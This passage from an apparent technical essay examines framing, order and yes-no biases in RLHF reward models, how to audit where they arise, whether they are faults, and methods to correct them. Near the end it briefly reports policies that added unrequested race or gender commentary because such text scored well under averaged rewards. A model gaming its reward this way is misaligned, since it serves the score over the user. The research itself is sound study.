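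The gaps on the Reddit dilemmas are compatible with this kind of amplification, but they don't show that it happened. A λ of about 0.13 would turn the human shift of about 0.2 into the largest chatbot shift, 1.4. However, the human figure describes people's own answers, not their choices between replies, and Cheung and colleagues found no human lean towards "no" that training could have amplified.

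The calculation also depends on three assumptions. The first is that training reaches the optimum, but real training runs stop earlier. The second is that the reward model's score is the only reward, but developers often combine it with others, such as safety checks. The third is that the training prompts include similar dilemmas or that the policy generalises to them.

The effect of λ depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score is equivalent to halving λ. A developer who rescales the scores during training has to use the rescaled scores in the formula.

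A chatbot can also recommend the same option in thousands of ways. The factor of 20 applies to the recommendation as a whole only if every reply that recommends A gains 0.3 over every reply that recommends B. If the gain is larger for some phrasings, the policy will shift towards them, and the average gain will understate the change.

A test that counts the chatbot's choices will miss the amplification unless the policy is close to undecided. If the margins are 2.0 and 1.7 under the two wordings and λ is 0.1, a policy that started out indifferent would choose A practically every time under both.

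### Tracing one shift through every stage

The same formula shows how to settle the dispute about origins. Taking logarithms under each wording and subtracting gives

shift in policy = shift in starting model + (shift in reward model) / λ

Here each shift is how much the log-odds or margin of A over B differs between the two wordings. A test of the finished chatbot measures only the left side. An auditor needs to run the same dilemmas at every stage to separate the parts on the right. The table uses invented figures, with λ set to 0.1, to show the results we would expect under four explanations.

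| Source of the shift | Base model | Starting model | Annotators' labels | Reward model | Finished chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Instruction examples | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Pretraining, with an unbiased reward model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Pretraining, with a reward model that keeps the bias | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |

The finished chatbot looks the same whether the shift comes from annotators or instruction examples, but the developer would have to fix different data in each case.

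The auditor can test the starting model and the chatbot with the same ratio of reply probabilities that she uses for the base model. She can also collect free-text answers from the chatbot and classify them as in Huang's experiment. To test the labels, she needs new annotators to choose between the two replies under each wording. If a reward model starts from a different base than the policy, she needs to test that base separately.

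If the developer trained the policy directly on comparisons, there is no reward model to test. The auditor can instead calculate the margin that the training implies:

implied margin = λ × {ln [π(A) / π(B)] − ln [π₀(A) / π₀(B)]}

These measurements show where a shift first appears, but they can't prove what caused it. Even if the labels and the reward model both show a shift of 0.3, the reward model's shift could have come from its base model. A stronger test would apply the cross-tuning method to preference data, using two base models and two sets of labels for the same moral prompts. Researchers would keep the annotators' original choices in one set and adjust the other so that both wordings of each dilemma had the same split. They would train reward models on all four combinations, with three random seeds each, and then train a policy against each of the 12 reward models. If the shift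 disappears with the adjusted labels, it came from the annotators. If it persists and differs between the two base models, the base model is the more likely source.

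## Deciding whether a shift is a fault or a faithful reflection of people

Suppose an audit traces a reward model's framing effect to the annotators, whose choices shift in the same direction by about the same amount. One developer might call the model faulty because rewording the same facts reverses which advice it scores higher. Another might reply that the model is meant to predict people's preferences, and that people do prefer different advice under the two wordings.

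The argument that the shift is a fault has three premises:

1. The two versions of the case are equivalent.
2. Equivalent cases deserve equal judgements.
3. The model judges the two versions unequally.

If all three premises are true, at least one of the model's judgements is wrong. A well-run test can establish that the model judges the versions unequally. Psychologists and philosophers have challenged the other two premises, but their objections succeed for only some effects.

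### What a choice of words can reveal

People rate beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". In *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) argue that logically equivalent descriptions are not information equivalent if listeners can infer something relevant to their choice from which description the speaker uses. Their reference entry *Framing Effects* gives the example of a research team. People are more likely to mention a team's success rate if the team is generally impressive, and its failure rate if it is generally poor, even when the two teams have the same record. A manager who hears about successes therefore has some reason to think well of the team.

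A language model could learn this regularity from ordinary text, and a reward model built on it might then treat a user's wording as evidence. That inference may be sound in real use, since a surgeon who quotes a 90% survival rate may be hinting that this is a good result for such an operation. It is a mistake in an audit, where the auditor writes every case both ways. To test for it, the auditor can add a sentence to both prompts saying that a coin toss decided how to describe the figures. If the shift shrinks, the model was probably treating the wording as evidence. A shift that doesn't shrink wouldn't rule this out, because the model may have ignored the added sentence.

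Sher and McKenzie's evidence comes from descriptions of a single feature, such as the fat in beef. They leave open whether the same reasoning applies to risky choices like the disease problem.

### "At least 200" or "exactly 200"

In the disease problem, people may read "200" as "at least 200". In an experiment described in Mandel's *Communicating numeric quantities in context* (2015), participants chose between two plans for saving 600 people in a war zone, then explained how they had read the number in the certain plan. 64% read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most".

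If every total the wording allows, up to 600, is equally likely, "at least 200 will be saved" means 400 survivors on average, while "at least 400 will die" means 100. The gamble saves 200 on average in both versions. Someone trying to save the most people should therefore choose the certain plan in the first version and the gamble in the second. Mandel found a framing effect only among people who had read the numbers as "at least".

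That finding is weaker than it looks. Fewer than a third of the participants read the numbers as exact, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect among them. They also explained their reading after choosing, so some may have picked the reading that justified their choice.

A more direct test is to put "exactly" before the numbers. When Mandel did this in another experiment, the gap between the two wordings fell from 32 percentage points to 16, but the drop could have been due to chance. Simmons and Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the procedure with about 98 people per version, compared with Mandel's 38, and still found a strong framing effect. They also report results from a colleague's classes, where 63% of students chose to save exactly 200 people and 25% chose to let exactly 400 die. That is a margin shift of 1.6, so ambiguity about the numbers can't explain most of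 the effect.

Describing both halves of the outcome has a larger effect. When Mandel's text said that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, the share of participants who read the number as "at least" that many fell to 24%, and the framing effect disappeared. But this wording mentions survivors and victims in both versions, so it weakens the framing as well as reducing the ambiguity.

An auditor can test a reward model with all three forms. A shift that appears only with the bare numbers may reflect a reasonable reading of them. A shift that persists with "exactly" added is much harder to justify, and one that persists with the full description is more persistent than the effect Mandel found in people.

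### Reasonable inferences with bad results

The fact that a wording carries information doesn't necessarily mean a model's advice should depend on it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, gave 597 people a report that the sexes perform equally well at maths. One version stated that girls do as well as boys, which implies that boys set the standard, and the other stated that boys do as well as girls. The researchers asked which sex was naturally more skilled, and which part of the report had most influenced the answer. Among people who did not mention the comparison as an influence, 77% chose boys after the first version and 35% after the second. Among those who did mention it, the figures were 51% and 29%.

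In this experiment and a follow-up, people who were better at detecting implied meanings were more likely to show the effect. Holmes and colleagues conclude that many framing effects are a natural product of communication and not irrational. Yet the inference led people to endorse a stereotype that the report contradicted. A reward model that detects implications well could do the same. The auditor therefore has to ask whether the inference is reasonable and, separately, whether anyone would want the advice to depend on it.

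### Doing harm and allowing it

The premise that equivalent cases deserve equal judgements is hardest to apply to acts and omissions, because philosophers disagree about whether the cases are morally equivalent. In 1975, James Rachels imagined two men who each stand to inherit if a young cousin dies. One drowns his cousin in the bath. The other comes in to do the same, finds his cousin has slipped and is already drowning, and watches. Rachels thought the two men equally bad and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

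Defenders of the distinction reply that comparing one pair of villains can't show that it never matters. Philippa Foot compared rescuers who hurry past one stranded person to save five with rescuers who could reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road. One person dies and five live in both cases, but it seems permissible to leave the stranded person and wrong to run over the trapped one. Foot thought this was because people have a stronger claim not to be harmed than to be helped.

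If Foot was right, a sluice keeper who diverts a flood onto a village wrongs its residents in a way that a keeper who lets the water run its course does not. A reward model's preference for leaving the sluice alone could then be a defensible moral view, even though the preference remains when the villages are swapped.

But this defence applies only when acting would harm someone. It doesn't justify preferring inaction when acting means giving up an evening to help a roommate. Cheung and colleagues found that chatbots favoured inaction whether or not acting would have broken a moral rule, so the defence can justify at most part of that preference. An auditor should write one set of dilemmas in which acting harms someone and another in which it doesn't, and report the results separately.

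Yes-no bias has no comparable defence. If the keeper must either open the sluice or leave it closed, a model that answers "no" to both options contradicts itself, whether or not doing harm is worse than allowing it.

### Order effects as learning

*Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (Horne and Livengood, 2017) divides order effects into two types. Updating effects appear in the answers people give while working through the cases. For example, someone who has just judged the footbridge case has something new to consider when judging the switch case. Genuine ordering effects are differences that remain after everyone has seen all the cases.

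Horne and Livengood argue that neither updating effects nor genuine ordering effects show moral judgement to be unreliable. Updating effects are well documented, but people who change their minds after thinking about a related case may simply have learned something. Genuine ordering effects are more worrying, but the evidence for them is weak. Distrusting every judgement that is sensitive to order would also mean distrusting perception, memory and testimony.

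The results from philosophers partly support them. The shift in support for the doctrine of double effect, measured after both cases, was a genuine ordering effect, but it did not reappear in the later study. But learning probably doesn't explain the shifts in experts' judgements of the cases themselves, because Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that people who already knew the trolley problem, or who reported already having a stable opinion, shifted as much as everyone else. Schwitzgebel also replies that order effects in some perception are no reason to distrust all of it, since what matters is how large and how common the effects are.

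The usual carry-over test for a reward model can detect only the updating type, because only one of the two prompts contains the footbridge case. To test for a genuine ordering effect, an auditor can describe both cases in every prompt, vary which comes first, and score the same replies to a final question about the switch case. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which a reader learns two facts shouldn't affect their final belief, so a shift in this version of the test can't be justified as learning.

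### One act under two descriptions

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that some framing effects are rational. His example is Agamemnon, who in Greek myth has to sacrifice his daughter before his fleet can sail. Agamemnon would rather obey the goddess Artemis than fail his men, and would rather fail his men than murder his daughter, although he knows that obeying Artemis means murdering his daughter. Bermúdez holds that each description of the sacrifice draws attention to real reasons, so a person can be moved by both without making a mistake.

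Weisel and Zultan (2022), in *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, argue that Agamemnon can value obedience and abhor murder without having conflicting preferences about sacrificing his daughter, because the sacrifice is a single outcome with both aspects. They object that attributing conflicting preferences to him confuses preferences between outcomes with preferences between aspects of outcomes.

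Their distinction is useful for checking prompts. Suppose one prompt asks about "getting my father round-the-clock care" and another about "moving my father out of his home". Each mentions something the other omits, so a different margin may be reasonable. If both prompts describe the care and the loss of the home, and differ only in the closing phrase, they give the model the same reasons, and a shift is much harder to justify.

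### Are unstable judgements worth predicting?

In 2008, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to argue against relying on moral intuitions without independent support. Wording and order don't affect whether an act is wrong, but they change many people's intuitions about it. People usually can't tell which of their intuitions have changed, so they need some other reason to believe an intuition before relying on it, just as someone who knows that several thermometers in a box are broken needs to check the one she picks.

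Demaree-Cotton replies that the effects are too small to support this conclusion, since she estimates that four in five judgements would stay the same. That figure is an upper limit, as McDonald and colleagues' objection implies. Even at that limit, if an argument depends on five intuitions, each with an independent 80% chance of being stable, the chance that all five are stable is only 33%.

In *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, Kauppinen offers another defense of ethicists' use of thought experiments, arguing that expertise with them depends on how people consider the scenarios. If so, a quick survey may fail to measure that expertise. But requiring participants to pause and reflect had no measurable effect in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, so defenders need to show that some better way of considering a scenario makes a difference.

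An auditor can check a reward model's judgements one at a time. If the same reply ranks higher under every wording, framing gives no reason to doubt that ranking, though it may be wrong for other reasons. If the ranking reverses, the model's scores alone can't show which reply is better. The problem is more serious for a developer who treats agreement with annotators as proof of good moral advice, because a model can agree with annotators perfectly and still reverse its advice whenever a change in wording reverses their judgement.

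### Three targets for one model

The two developers disagree in large part because they want a reward model to predict different things. It could predict what annotators choose, what people would endorse on reflection, or what is right.

In the earlier example, the disease problem shifts a model's margin by 1.4. Suppose new annotators compare the same two replies, and 71% choose the one recommending the certain programme when the prompt counts survivors, but 40% do when it counts deaths, a shift of 1.3. The auditor then shows them both versions of the prompt side by side and lets them choose again for each. Now 57% choose the certain programme under the survivor wording and 52% under the death wording, a shift of 0.2.

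| Target | Shift the model should have | Error in a shift of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| What annotators choose | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| What people endorse on reflection | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| What is right, if the wordings are equivalent | 0 | 1.4 |

The same result is nearly perfect as a prediction of annotators' choices but almost entirely an error by the other two standards. Removing the shift would make the model a worse predictor of those choices.

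Each target has problems. A model that predicts annotators will reproduce the answers of people with no real opinion along with everyone else's. Reflection has no natural stopping point, and people may reach different conclusions depending on how long they think and what they know. A developer who wants the model to score what is right needs a moral theory, and a theory that follows Rachels would assign the omission effect a different value than one that follows Foot.

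OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is an example of a stated target. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI, October 2026) organises the Spec around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation and explains it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them".

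Of the three targets, this is closest to what people endorse on reflection, but it concerns the particular user rather than the average annotator. A man deciding about his mother's operation wants the same things for her whether he mentions the survival rate or the death rate, so advice that changes with the wording serves him badly. Under a new subsection on context, models should also use conversations and memories as evidence of what people want. If his phrasing shows that he cares most about sparing her pain, the advice should take that into account.

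OpenAI has largely rejected the third target. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions on a very broad scale.

The Spec doesn't settle what to do about effects such as omission bias. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The Spec also describes the finished chatbot, whereas a reward model is only one of the tools used to produce it. An auditor should therefore ask the developer to write down the target for each effect before seeing the results.

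### Should models keep human framing effects?

Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) put this question to developers in *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*. Their dataset, WildFrame, is built from 1,000 clearly positive or negative statements in Amazon reviews. A language model added a clause with the opposite sentiment to each statement. For example, someone who has won a prize adds that they lost their friends because of it. Five people then judged whether the whole text was positive or negative. The judgements of eleven language models correlated with people's at 0.52 or higher, and within the GPT family the correlation rose from 0.52 for GPT-3.5 to 0.61 for GPT-5-mini.

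Lior and colleagues conclude that the right amount of human-like sensitivity depends on the task. They suggest it may be useful in education or mental health, while legal work may call for consistency.

WildFrame doesn't test invariance, however, because its framings add new information. A careful reader should think less of the prize after learning that it led to losing one's friends. The correlations therefore show that models weigh mixed information somewhat as people do, but they don't measure the size of the effect. If a model's shifts were exactly twice as large as people's on every text, the correlation would still be 1.

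The division by task also combines a reply's warmth with its recommendation, which an auditor can test separately. A chatbot for distressed people could respond to a despairing tone with more warmth and still recommend the same course of action. To check, the auditor can score a warm and a neutral reply that give the same recommendation, then two equally warm replies that give different recommendations. A developer may want the score gap in the first pair to change with the user's wording and the gap in the second pair to stay the same.

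Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, argue that the effort to remove such biases rests on the doubtful assumptions that biases don't help people think and that a model without them would be neutral. Biases often help people reach satisfactory decisions, and a doctor may choose a positive or negative description of a treatment in light of the alternatives. On neutrality, they imagine a self-driving car that will hit three pedestrians unless it turns and hits one instead. A car biased towards inaction keeps going, but neither option is neutral.

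Removing a bias doesn't make a model neutral, but that is no reason to keep the bias. People can object to advice that changes for no reason without believing that advice can be neutral.

The value of a bias also depends on how much harm it does. Dentella and colleagues give the example of two treatments, one with a 10% death rate and one with a 90% survival rate. Most people prefer the second, and because the treatments are equally good, the preference does no harm. If the second treatment had an 88% survival rate, the same preference would lead to two more deaths per 100 patients. An auditor can measure how much harm a model's bias could do by gradually making the favourably described option worse until the model stops preferring it.

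Dentella and colleagues suggest either removing all such biases or keeping those that work well in practice. They point out that judging what works well requires deciding which outcomes are desirable, and that this varies with the situation and the people involved. This is a good reason to judge each effect separately. It doesn't justify keeping yes-no bias, because contradictory answers to the same question can't both serve the person asking.

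### Sorting a result

In the first stage, the auditor collects human choices between the same replies the reward model scored, showing each person only one version of the prompt. She then converts the model's margins to the same scale as the human choices and compares how much each shifts between versions. In the second stage, she shows people both versions side by side to see whether they still choose differently for each.

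| Result | Model's shift compared with people's | If people keep the difference | If people withdraw the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Same direction, similar size | Acceptable for prediction and reflection | Acceptable for prediction, a fault for reflection |
| Amplified | Same direction, larger | The excess is a fault | The excess is a fault for prediction, and the whole shift for reflection |
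| Reversed | Opposite direction | A fault | A fault |
| Absent in people | People don't shift | There is no difference to keep, so a fault | A fault |

A model can also shift less than people do. It then predicts annotators less accurately, but comes closer to what people endorse if they retract the difference between their answers.

The auditor needs to decide in advance how closely the model's shift must match people's. With a tolerance of 0.2, she could call a result human-like only if the whole confidence interval for the difference between the two shifts falls between −0.2 and 0.2. If the interval runs from −0.1 to 0.6, the result is inconclusive, and she needs more scenarios or more people. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) used a similar rule with a threshold of 10 percentage points. The researchers let six models read extra information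 before choosing between a safe option and a gamble. Across 18 combinations of model and amount of information, the framing gap was within the threshold in two, and framing still swayed the model in ten. The other six were inconclusive and would have been counted as passes or failures without that third category.

In the side-by-side stage, some people may change their answers to match only because the auditor has pointed out the difference and they want to appear consistent. To check for this, she should include pairs that differ in something important, such as 200 survivors in one version and 300 in the other. If people make their answers match on those pairs too, the procedure is biasing them towards consistency. She should also ask them to choose again rather than defend their earlier choices, since Wu found that people will justify choices they never made.

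People may also disagree after seeing both versions. If half keep the difference and half withdraw it, the shift in the new choices will fall between zero and the original shift. The auditor should report the split along with the average, because the split shows that reflection hasn't settled the question.

### Four worked cases

The figures below are invented, except that the model's leans towards "no" and inaction match the earlier sluice example, and the last row repeats the disease problem. The auditor calculated each effect the same way for people and the model.

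| Effect | People who see one version | People who see both | Reward model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a list | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 | Amplified |
| Lean towards "no" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | Absent in people |
| Lean towards inaction | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Amplified |
| Lives saved or lives lost | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.4 | Human-like |

The model's position shift is 0.4 too large if the target is to predict people's responses and 0.5 too large if the target is to reflect what they endorse, so the developer can treat it as a fault under either target. People are unlikely to defend a position effect once they notice it. The shift could be justified if order is informative, since users may mention the option they prefer first. The auditor can rule this out by stating in the prompt that the order is random.

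**Yes-no.** People in this example don't lean towards "no", so the whole 0.4 is a fault by every standard. The classification can change with the dilemmas. On the Reddit stories that Cheung and colleagues used, people's answers differed slightly between the two forms of the question, so a larger effect in a model would count as amplified. The developer would still want to remove the effect, since people who see that their two answers contradict each other have no reason to keep both.

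**Omission.** People in this example still lean towards inaction after seeing both versions, so if the target is to predict people's judgments or match their judgments on reflection, only the excess of 0.3 is a fault. Real people might well do the same when acting harms somebody. About three-quarters of the students in Lanteri and colleagues' study saw a moral difference between killing and letting die. If the target is what is right, the answer depends on the moral theory. Someone who agrees with Rachels will object to the entire 0.6, while someone who agrees with Foot may think the keeper should never divert the flood and that 0.6 is too small.

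A model's lean towards inaction is more clearly a fault in everyday dilemmas where acting harms nobody, because the people Cheung and colleagues tested showed no such lean there. Averaging these with dilemmas where acting does harm someone in one omission score would hide the difference between a fault and a contested moral view.

Gain-loss framing is the only one of the four cases in which changing the developer's goal reverses the verdict on whether the shift is a fault. The developer should keep the shift if the goal is to predict annotators' judgments, but remove nearly all of it if the goal is to satisfy people on reflection.

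Tests of language models suggest that the classification of a shift may change with the prompt. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found almost no framing effect in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B when the prompt gave no hint of the experiment, because the model nearly always chose the certain option. When the prompt named the effect, the model chose that option 99.4% of the time when outcomes were framed as gains and 37.5% when they were framed as losses. When the researchers also gave the model a persona, the effect reversed, and on newly invented scenarios the model chose the certain option 46 percentage points less often for gains than for losses.

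The gap in the version that named the effect is another reason for the auditor to compare margins. In percentage points, the gap is 62, which looks roughly human-like next to the 50 among Tversky and Kahneman's students. As a margin, it looks strongly amplified, at about 5.6 compared with their 2.2, because a share above 99% implies a very strong preference.

An auditor can't classify a large shift without human answers to the same prompts. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), a logically equivalent change to the prompt raised the share of responses choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%. People given the same change might shift less, by a similar amount, or not at all. The auditor should collect human answers for each scenario, keep the name of the effect out of the prompt, and classify results separately for each persona or set of system instructions the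 developer uses in training.

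## Correcting the shift, and what the correction costs

Once developers have decided which shifts are faults, they can try to remove them while annotators are choosing, during reward model training, or afterward. An early correction changes what the model learns but requires new labels. Developers can apply a late correction to an existing model, though it usually corrects fewer effects.

### Changing how annotators choose

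Random display order stops position from favouring one kind of reply, but it still shrinks the margins. A developer who saves the order can avoid this by adding a position term to the training formula:

P(y preferred to y′) = sigmoid(r(x, y) − r(x, y′) + b × s)

Here s is +1 if the annotator saw y first and −1 if she saw it second. The developer estimates b along with the scores during training, then drops it. In the dementia example, this recovers the true margin of 1.0 instead of 0.94. Shuffling the order of the items similarly turns carry-over effects into noise, but neither step corrects for framing effects.

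To reduce framing effects, the developer can show each annotator both wordings before she chooses. In the earlier disease example, this cut the shift in people's choices from 1.3 to 0.2, and a reward model trained on the choices made after seeing both wordings would have a smaller shift to learn. But someone has to write an equivalent version of each prompt, and annotators have twice as much to read. That may be practical for a few thousand moral prompts but not for a whole dataset. Some annotators will also match their answers just to look consistent.

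Training the annotators might also help, given the results in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. The training would have to be specific, though, because people with graduate degrees in philosophy were still affected by the disease framing.

A "no preference" button helps when some annotators have no opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the distribution of answers. Suppose 70% of annotators have a real preference with a margin of 1.0, and the other 30% choose whichever reply the wording suggests. The share choosing the first reply is then 81% under one wording and 51% under the other, which shifts the margin by 1.4. If the 30% press the button instead, the shift disappears. The developer can drop their answers, which gives a margin of 1.0, or count each as half a vote for each reply, which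 gives 0.67.

An opt-out button doesn't help with annotators whose preference comes from the wording, because they still feel they have a preference. It can also reduce the number of labels on difficult cases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that people may opt out when the options overwhelm them, so the labels on the hardest dilemmas would come mostly from the most confident annotators.

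### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter and colleagues replace the fixed rationality parameter, β, with a weight that varies from label to label. An LLM judge reads the prompt, the replies and the annotator's choice, and estimates D, the probability that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The weight is

weight = sigmoid(k × (t − D))

where t is a threshold and k controls how sharply the weight falls around it. With k = 10 and t = 0.5, a label with D = 0.8 gets a weight of sigmoid(−3), or 0.05, and a label with D = 0.2 gets 0.95.

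Suppose three annotators in four choose the biased answer. With every weight fixed at 1, the fitted margin for the unbiased answer is −1.1. If the biased choices get a weight of 0.05 and the others 0.95, the fitted margin rises to more than +2.5, so the answer that only one annotator in four chose now scores higher.

The researchers tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, such as anchoring and the sunk-cost fallacy. CogBias has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases, 29 of which they used. They reduced the options for each question to one unbiased answer and one biased answer. They simulated labels from biased annotators, rather than collecting labels from people, by marking the biased answer as preferred in three labels out of four. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used it to train a language model.

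On CogBias, the model trained with varying weights chose the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for the model trained with a fixed weight and 42.4% for the language model before any of this training. On BRU, the figures were 49.2% with varying weights and about 10% with fixed ones, but the test set had only 21 questions. Performance on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, did not fall significantly.

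These experiments used much sharper settings than k = 10. For CogBias, k was 30 and t was 0.4, so a label with D = 0.8 would get a weight of about 0.000006. The method therefore nearly deletes the labels that the judge flags, and its success depends on the judge's accuracy. The share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 kinds of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four on which it was less than 55% accurate.

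The method also depends on knowing the unbiased answer, and a contested moral dilemma has no such answer. Horter and colleagues used known answers to build the pairs, choose k and t, and measure success. On CogBias they also used 20 answered examples of each bias to correct the judge where it tended to point the wrong way.

Framing is also difficult to correct because neither choice is biased in itself. An annotator who picks the certain programme may have been swayed by the word "saved" or may just dislike gambling with lives. A judge that sees only one label can flag the prompt as risky, but both choices then get the same low weight, so the same reply still wins. When Horter and colleagues scored only the scenario in this way on BRU, the model chose the unbiased answer 9.4% of the time, about the same as with a fixed weight.

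They acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's explicit choices risks paternalism, but argue that they do so only where long-running experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That may justify correcting the sunk-cost fallacy, but not omission bias, which some philosophers consider sound judgement.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lowers the weight of suspect labels without needing a correct answer. During training, the method edits the formatting, length or tone of the preferred reply without changing its content, and measures how far the margin moves. The weight is 1 minus the average movement, with an extra deduction for reversals and a minimum of 0.1. If the margin is 1.2 and two edits change it to 0.8 and 0.6, the average movement is 0.5, so the weight is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

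On the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style distracts reward models from content, this correction raised a four-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41.3% to 50.0%. When the researchers computed the weights only once, before training, accuracy fell to 38.5%, because the untrained model had not yet learned the shortcuts they wanted to detect.

A version for framing would reword the prompt and leave the replies unchanged. It might work poorly on moral questions, because labels for the dilemmas most sensitive to wording would lose the most weight. The model would then learn little from people about those dilemmas and could keep whatever preference its base model had.

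### Training for consistent margins

A more direct method is to penalise inconsistency during training. *reWordBench* describes a reward model trained on helpfulness ratings with a language model's paraphrase of each reply. The researchers added a penalty to the usual loss:

penalty = α × [r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ)]²

where ỹ is the paraphrase and α, set to 10, controls the strength. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, on the original text and on text altered in the benchmark's 28 ways.

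| Type of prompt | Original text, ordinary training | Original text, with penalty | Altered text, ordinary training | Altered text, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 | 90.5 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Hard chat | 70.6 | 66.4 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 | 78.9 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 | 84.9 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 points on the original text and raised it by three to four points on altered text in three categories. The gains extended to alterations absent from the training data, such as typing errors. Accuracy fell on both kinds of text for safety prompts, which are probably the closest of the four categories to moral questions. The researchers suggest that this happened because the training data had no explicit safety examples, so a developer correcting moral judgements should include moral prompts there.

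These results come from paraphrasing replies. The researchers also tried paraphrasing prompts, which a framing correction would require, and found in preliminary experiments that it worked less well. In a Bradley-Terry model, a penalty on raw scores would also punish differences between prompts that have no effect on preferences. The penalty should apply to margins instead:

penalty = α × {[r(x₁, A) − r(x₁, B)] − [r(x₂, A) − r(x₂, B)]}²

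The expression in braces is the framing effect. As α grows, the two margins merge into one. In the disease example, 71% of annotators chose the certain programme under the survivor wording and 40% under the death wording. If the training data contains both wordings equally often, the merged margin is 0.22, which corresponds to the average share of 55.5%. A model that predicts the majority choice under each wording matches 65.5% of these labels, while the invariant model matches only 55.5%. If the goal is to predict annotators, consistency therefore lowers accuracy by ten percentage points.

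The penalty also can't determine which reply is better, because the merged margin depends on how often each wording appears. The margin is 0.75 if nine in ten prompts are worded in terms of survivors, but −0.28 if nine in ten are worded in terms of deaths, in which case the model consistently recommends the gamble.

A model can also satisfy the penalty by making all its margins small. To prevent this, the developer can add pairs of prompts that differ in something important, such as 200 survivors in one and 300 in the other. *PACT* (2026), a method for training models that answer with a single token, penalises a model whose preference moves too little when one relevant fact changes. Using both penalties would teach a reward model which differences to ignore and which to respond to.

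### Removing a direction from a finished model

Without retraining, a developer can still edit the model's internal state. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the prompt and reply as a long list of numbers, the activation h. To find a position effect, Fein and colleagues averaged the activations for replies that chose an option in a given position, averaged those for replies that chose an option elsewhere, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is a direction p. They then removed the part of every activation that lies along it:

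new h = h − (p · h) p

The product p · h measures how far the activation h extends in direction p. For lists with four lettered options, the correction removed a separate direction for each position.

The correction worked best on DeBERTa, the oldest model. On maths questions with lettered options, the standard deviation of its accuracy across positions fell from 27.7 percentage points to 4.3. For AllenAI's model it fell from 10.8 to 7.9, and for the Llama-based Skywork model it stayed at about 7.6. When the options appeared in a sentence, the Skywork model's gap between first and last place fell from 24.3 points to 19.1. Most of the position effect therefore remained in the models that a developer would be more likely to use.

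Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa accounted for most of the loss, and none of the other four models lost more than 0.7 points. Fein and colleagues had set 5 points as the largest acceptable loss. That limit is generous, since about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

The correction can also shrink the margin between good and bad replies, which accuracy doesn't measure. In the larger Qwen-based Skywork model, the average margin fell from 10.68 to 6.94. Unless the developer rescales the scores, reinforcement learning will then behave roughly as if the drift penalty λ were one and a half times as large.

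Two biases were hard to remove: agreement with the user's opinion and a preference for the writing style of particular language models. When Fein and colleagues removed an agreement direction from AllenAI's model, it accepted wrong suggestions on maths questions 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6%. The share of its wrong answers that correct suggestions fixed fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. They concluded that the agreement direction overlaps with information the model needs.

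They did not try to remove a framing effect. A direction that separates prompts about survivors from prompts about deaths would be a poor choice, because both replies share the prompt and most of the change would cancel out of the margin. A developer could instead average this difference over many scenarios:

[h(x₁, A) − h(x₁, B)] − [h(x₂, A) − h(x₂, B)]

If the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, removing this direction makes the average framing effect exactly zero on the scenarios used to calculate the direction. This is true even if the direction is unrelated to framing in other scenarios, so testing the correction requires new scenarios.

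### Averaging over wordings

Developers can also leave the model unchanged, score the same replies under several wordings and average the margins. In the disease example, margins of 0.8 and −0.6 average to 0.1 whichever wording the user typed, as long as the software generates the same set of wordings from either one. Using two wordings doubles the amount of scoring, and combining them with two orders of the options quadruples it. The developer also needs a reliable way to write the alternative wordings.

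The guarantee covers only the wordings in the set. A third wording that mentions both survivors and deaths might give a margin of 0.5. A slight preference for a label could also reverse the sign of an average as small as 0.1.

Averaging can also go wrong when a policy is trained on the averaged scores. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained language models on pairs of prompts that differed only in a person's race or gender. In one method, they scored each reply under both prompts, swapping words such as "he" and "she" to fit, and averaged the two scores. A reply that scores 10 and 2 then beats one that scores 5 and 5, although the second is more consistent. Models trained this way added paragraphs of unrequested commentary about race or gender, which the researchers suspect scored well under both prompts.

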